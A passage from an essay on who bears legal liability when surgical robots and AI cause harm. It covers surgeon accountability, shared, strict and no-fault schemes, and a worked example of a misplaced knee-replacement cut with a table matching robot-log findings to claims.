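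None of this shows what a real jury would do after days of expert testimony and argument. The ratings and percentages also concern only the doctor, so they can't show whether jurors would move blame from a machine's maker to the person supervising it, which is the main part of Elish's claim.

### The case for a named person

Others worry more that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) want surgeons to stay responsible, with a form of control suited to each level of autonomy. They see no serious problem with teleoperated robots, because the surgeon controls the whole operation. But they accept that in some emergencies a robot may have to act without human control, if that is best for the patient.

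Jacobs (2026) says in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that patients must understand who is accountable if something goes wrong. Many doctors expect to be held accountable themselves. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist says of AI errors that "it's still going to be the doctor". *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) agrees that the surgeon, or sometimes the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible, but warns that AI decisions could leave a team unsure who is in charge.

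It helps to make one named person responsible for a check, because when several people share it, each may assume that another has done it. Someone who must later explain an injury to the patient also has a good reason to refuse a machine that seems unsafe. These are reasons to hold someone accountable, but not to make a surgeon pay for a defect the surgeon couldn't have seen.

### Shared, strict or no-fault liability

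Htin would keep negligence as the basis for claims but divide the duties. The organisation using an AI system would have to design around human limits, and the developer would have to show that the system was robust. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The weakness is that someone injured by the system would get nothing from a developer that had followed the standard.

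Strict liability would compensate the injured person without proof of carelessness, though the EU's version still requires a defect. Htin objects that strict liability discourages innovation and doesn't suit software that changes after sale. The objection about software is weaker now that the EU's directive covers updates. Whether strict liability discourages innovation is harder to judge, because makers can insure against claims and spread the cost across all their customers.

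A no-fault scheme can compensate an injured person even if the machine had no defect. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Such a scheme seems best for a patient whose injury nobody can explain. But it gives makers little reason to improve their machines unless it charges them more when their machines injure more people, which still requires finding out what went wrong.

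### One misplaced cut

Suppose a robot proposes a plan for a knee replacement and the surgeon approves it. The robot then cuts 4 millimetres too deep into the shin bone, and the patient needs another operation. The patient's strongest claim depends on what is in the robot's log.

| What the log shows | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The approved plan already included the deep cut, and the screen showed it clearly | Negligence by the surgeon; possibly a defect in the planning software |
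| The plan was right, but the bone moved and the surgeon skipped the last position check | Negligence by the surgeon, or by the hospital if it never taught the check |
| The surgeon did every check, but the cutter left the approved path | A defective product, against the maker or software supplier |
| The robot paused because the bone had moved, and a technician overrode the pause | Negligence by the hospital, which employs the technician |

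The surgeon's duty depends on the robot's level of autonomy. At level 1, the surgeon pushes the saw, so the main question is whether the surgeon pushed badly or the robot's boundary failed. At level 3, the surgeon's duty is mostly to review the plan, do the checks and stop the cutter if there is time. If the cut went wrong in half a second, even a careful surgeon could not have stopped it. At level 4, the robot might change the plan during the operation. The surgeon's earlier approval would then count for less, and the claim against the maker would usually be stronger.

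Suppose the maker knew that its position tracking was unreliable in patients with soft bones. If the maker warned nobody, the patient has a good claim for failure to warn. Warning only the surgeon might be enough in many states, but not in Washington. If the surgeon read the warning and went ahead anyway, the maker could blame the surgeon. In the EU, the warning wouldn't excuse the maker if the tracking was defective.

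Without a log, an American patient would have to rely on experts to reconstruct the cut, and could face the same difficulty as the patients in the TruDi suits, who have to connect the software to their injuries. If the law required the robot to keep a log, a European patient would be better off, because a court would presume that a robot without one was defective.

Even when the cause is clear, the patient might not collect compensation for the full loss. Suppose the loss is $400,000, and a court finds the surgeon 60% responsible and a defect in the robot 40%. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker owes $160,000, and the patient bears the rest if the surgeon can't pay. Under the EU's new rules, the patient could claim the whole loss from the maker, which would then have to try to recover the surgeon's share.
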